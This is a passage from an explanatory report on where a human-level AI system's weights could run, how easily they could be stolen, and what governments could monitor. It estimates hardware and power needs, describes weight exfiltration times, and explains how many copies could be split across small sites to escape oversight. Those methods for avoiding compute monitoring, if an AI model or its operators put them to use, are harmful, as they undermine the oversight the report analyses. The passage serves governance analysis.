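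| Cotra's transformative model | 300 trillion | 1,500 |

Even Cotra's model would fit in 21 racks, which draw about 4 megawatts. Colossus 2 has about 300 times as much power.

A single system's chips would not all have to be in one place, even if very long reasoning and thousands of cooperating agents made it occupy a large part of a fleet. Ord points out that companies can spread inference over different locations much more easily than training, so a shift towards inference scaling reduces the need for single giant sites. Agents working on separate attempts rarely need to exchange anything, and when they do, a delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters.

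Developers already serve their models from many places, so the weights aren't kept at only one or two sites. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude on their own cloud services, and cloud companies have AI chips in at least 33 countries. A developer could still keep the weights at one or two sites if the system were only for internal use.

Some networks even split a single request among computers owned by strangers. *Beyond Training* (2026) names Petals and Bittensor among the examples. This is slow for a model that writes one token at a time, because each token has to pass through every computer in turn. If ten computers each held a tenth of the model and each link took 50 milliseconds, a session could write only two tokens a second, about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. A user willing to wait could still get a good deal of work done this way.

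### Would the weights stay where they are?

A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit business connection and a day and a half over a 60-megabit home one, so its size does little to stop an insider or intruder with access from stealing it. Byrnes expects the weights of human-level systems to end up on the dark web "sooner or later", but he gives no evidence about how soon.

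Inference scaling would make stealing a system less attractive. If the system needs a hundred times the usual computing for each task, a thief who wants to use it widely still has to pay for all that computing. Ord adds that this protects less against someone who needs only a few answers, such as help acquiring a biological weapon. That person could afford to run the system for a long time on one problem, and could perhaps get the same result from a weaker model.

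Theft would be unnecessary if a developer released a model of similar ability. If open models kept the six- to seven-month lag they had in cybersecurity in October 2026, companies and governments around the world could soon run such a system on their own servers.

Models small enough for a home computer take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single top gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag was probably longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for benchmarks. A gaming card cannot hold a trillion-parameter model, so it could run a human-level system only after somebody had fitted the same abilities into a much smaller model.

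Byrnes gives a 75% chance that, three years after people widely know how to build a human-level AI, a gaming PC from 2023 would be enough to run one. This estimate doesn't cover the first system. He gives an 85% chance that a gaming PC from 2033 could run one at a fifth of human speed or faster.

Part of Byrnes's case is about memory. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which is what a person would have after permanently memorising 100 bits every second for 25 years. The graphics card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, can read that much from its memory 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes but kept his headline estimates, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. A hundred gigabytes would not fit in the 16 gigabytes of memory he had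 assumed, though it would fit on one Nvidia B200.

Byrnes's main reservation is still that researchers might use scale to make up for a missing principle of intelligence. He also allows that each of the brain's synapses may count as stored information, and a human-level system might then need 10 to 100 terabytes. That would fit on 50 to 500 B200s, or one to seven racks. So if Byrnes is wrong about memory, thousands of companies could still run the system, though hobbyists could not.

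### What could a government monitor?

The first copies will almost certainly run on chips that the developer already controls, probably at a few large sites. That gives governments their best chance to monitor them, but they would have to look beyond the largest sites, because nearly forty sites in Epoch AI's June 2026 data were large enough for a run of 10^26 operations. A government would probably learn more by monitoring the few companies that do frontier research, wherever their chips are. Without such monitoring, it might not hear about the system. According to Ord, the EU's AI Act requires oversight only once a developer puts a model on the European market, so a company could use a human-level system internally without triggering those rules.

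Most copies will later run wherever most of the chips are. The ten largest sites have between 17% and 24% of the world's AI computing, so switching them off would leave at least three quarters of it running. Rules for owners would cover more of it, since five American companies own 71% of the total. Such rules could require cloud companies to check who their large customers are and what they run. Ord expects these checks, and export controls on chips, to work less well as more companies become able to provide the computing. Kryś and colleagues think export controls will remain useful even if training spreads out. That seems right for now, because the largest training run over the internet still needed participants with eight of Nvidia's best chips.

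A copy could run in too many places for anyone to inspect them all. The AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 is equivalent to 2.5 million servers with eight H100 chips each, and each such server would have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model at half a byte per weight. Engineers have proposed chips that certify what they are running, but *Beyond Training* finds that such schemes face serious difficulties when the work is spread over computers with untrusted owners. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the political scientist Milton Mueller sees AI computing as no different from other work spread over many machines, so he thinks a government could regulate all of it only by controlling every network of computers, which he considers unrealistic.

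Some people reply that stray copies will not matter, because large companies will always have more capable systems. Byrnes disagrees, because a system's ability to cause a catastrophe depends on what it can do, not on how it compares with other systems. He also doubts that the companies with the best systems would use them to protect everyone else.

Mueller's objection is weaker if the aim is to limit how many copies run outside approved sites, rather than to prevent them all. A few hundred copies could run unnoticed in an ordinary office building. A million copies of a model like Kimi K2.6, each with 128,000 tokens of context, would need about 1,250 racks and 250 megawatts, nearly as much as Colossus 1. Their owner could divide them among hundreds of small sites without any of the sites attracting attention, but would still have to buy or rent about 90,000 of the most advanced chips, which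 could show up in sales and rental records. A single stolen copy on one server would not show up there, and the only reliable protection against that is to keep the weights from getting out.
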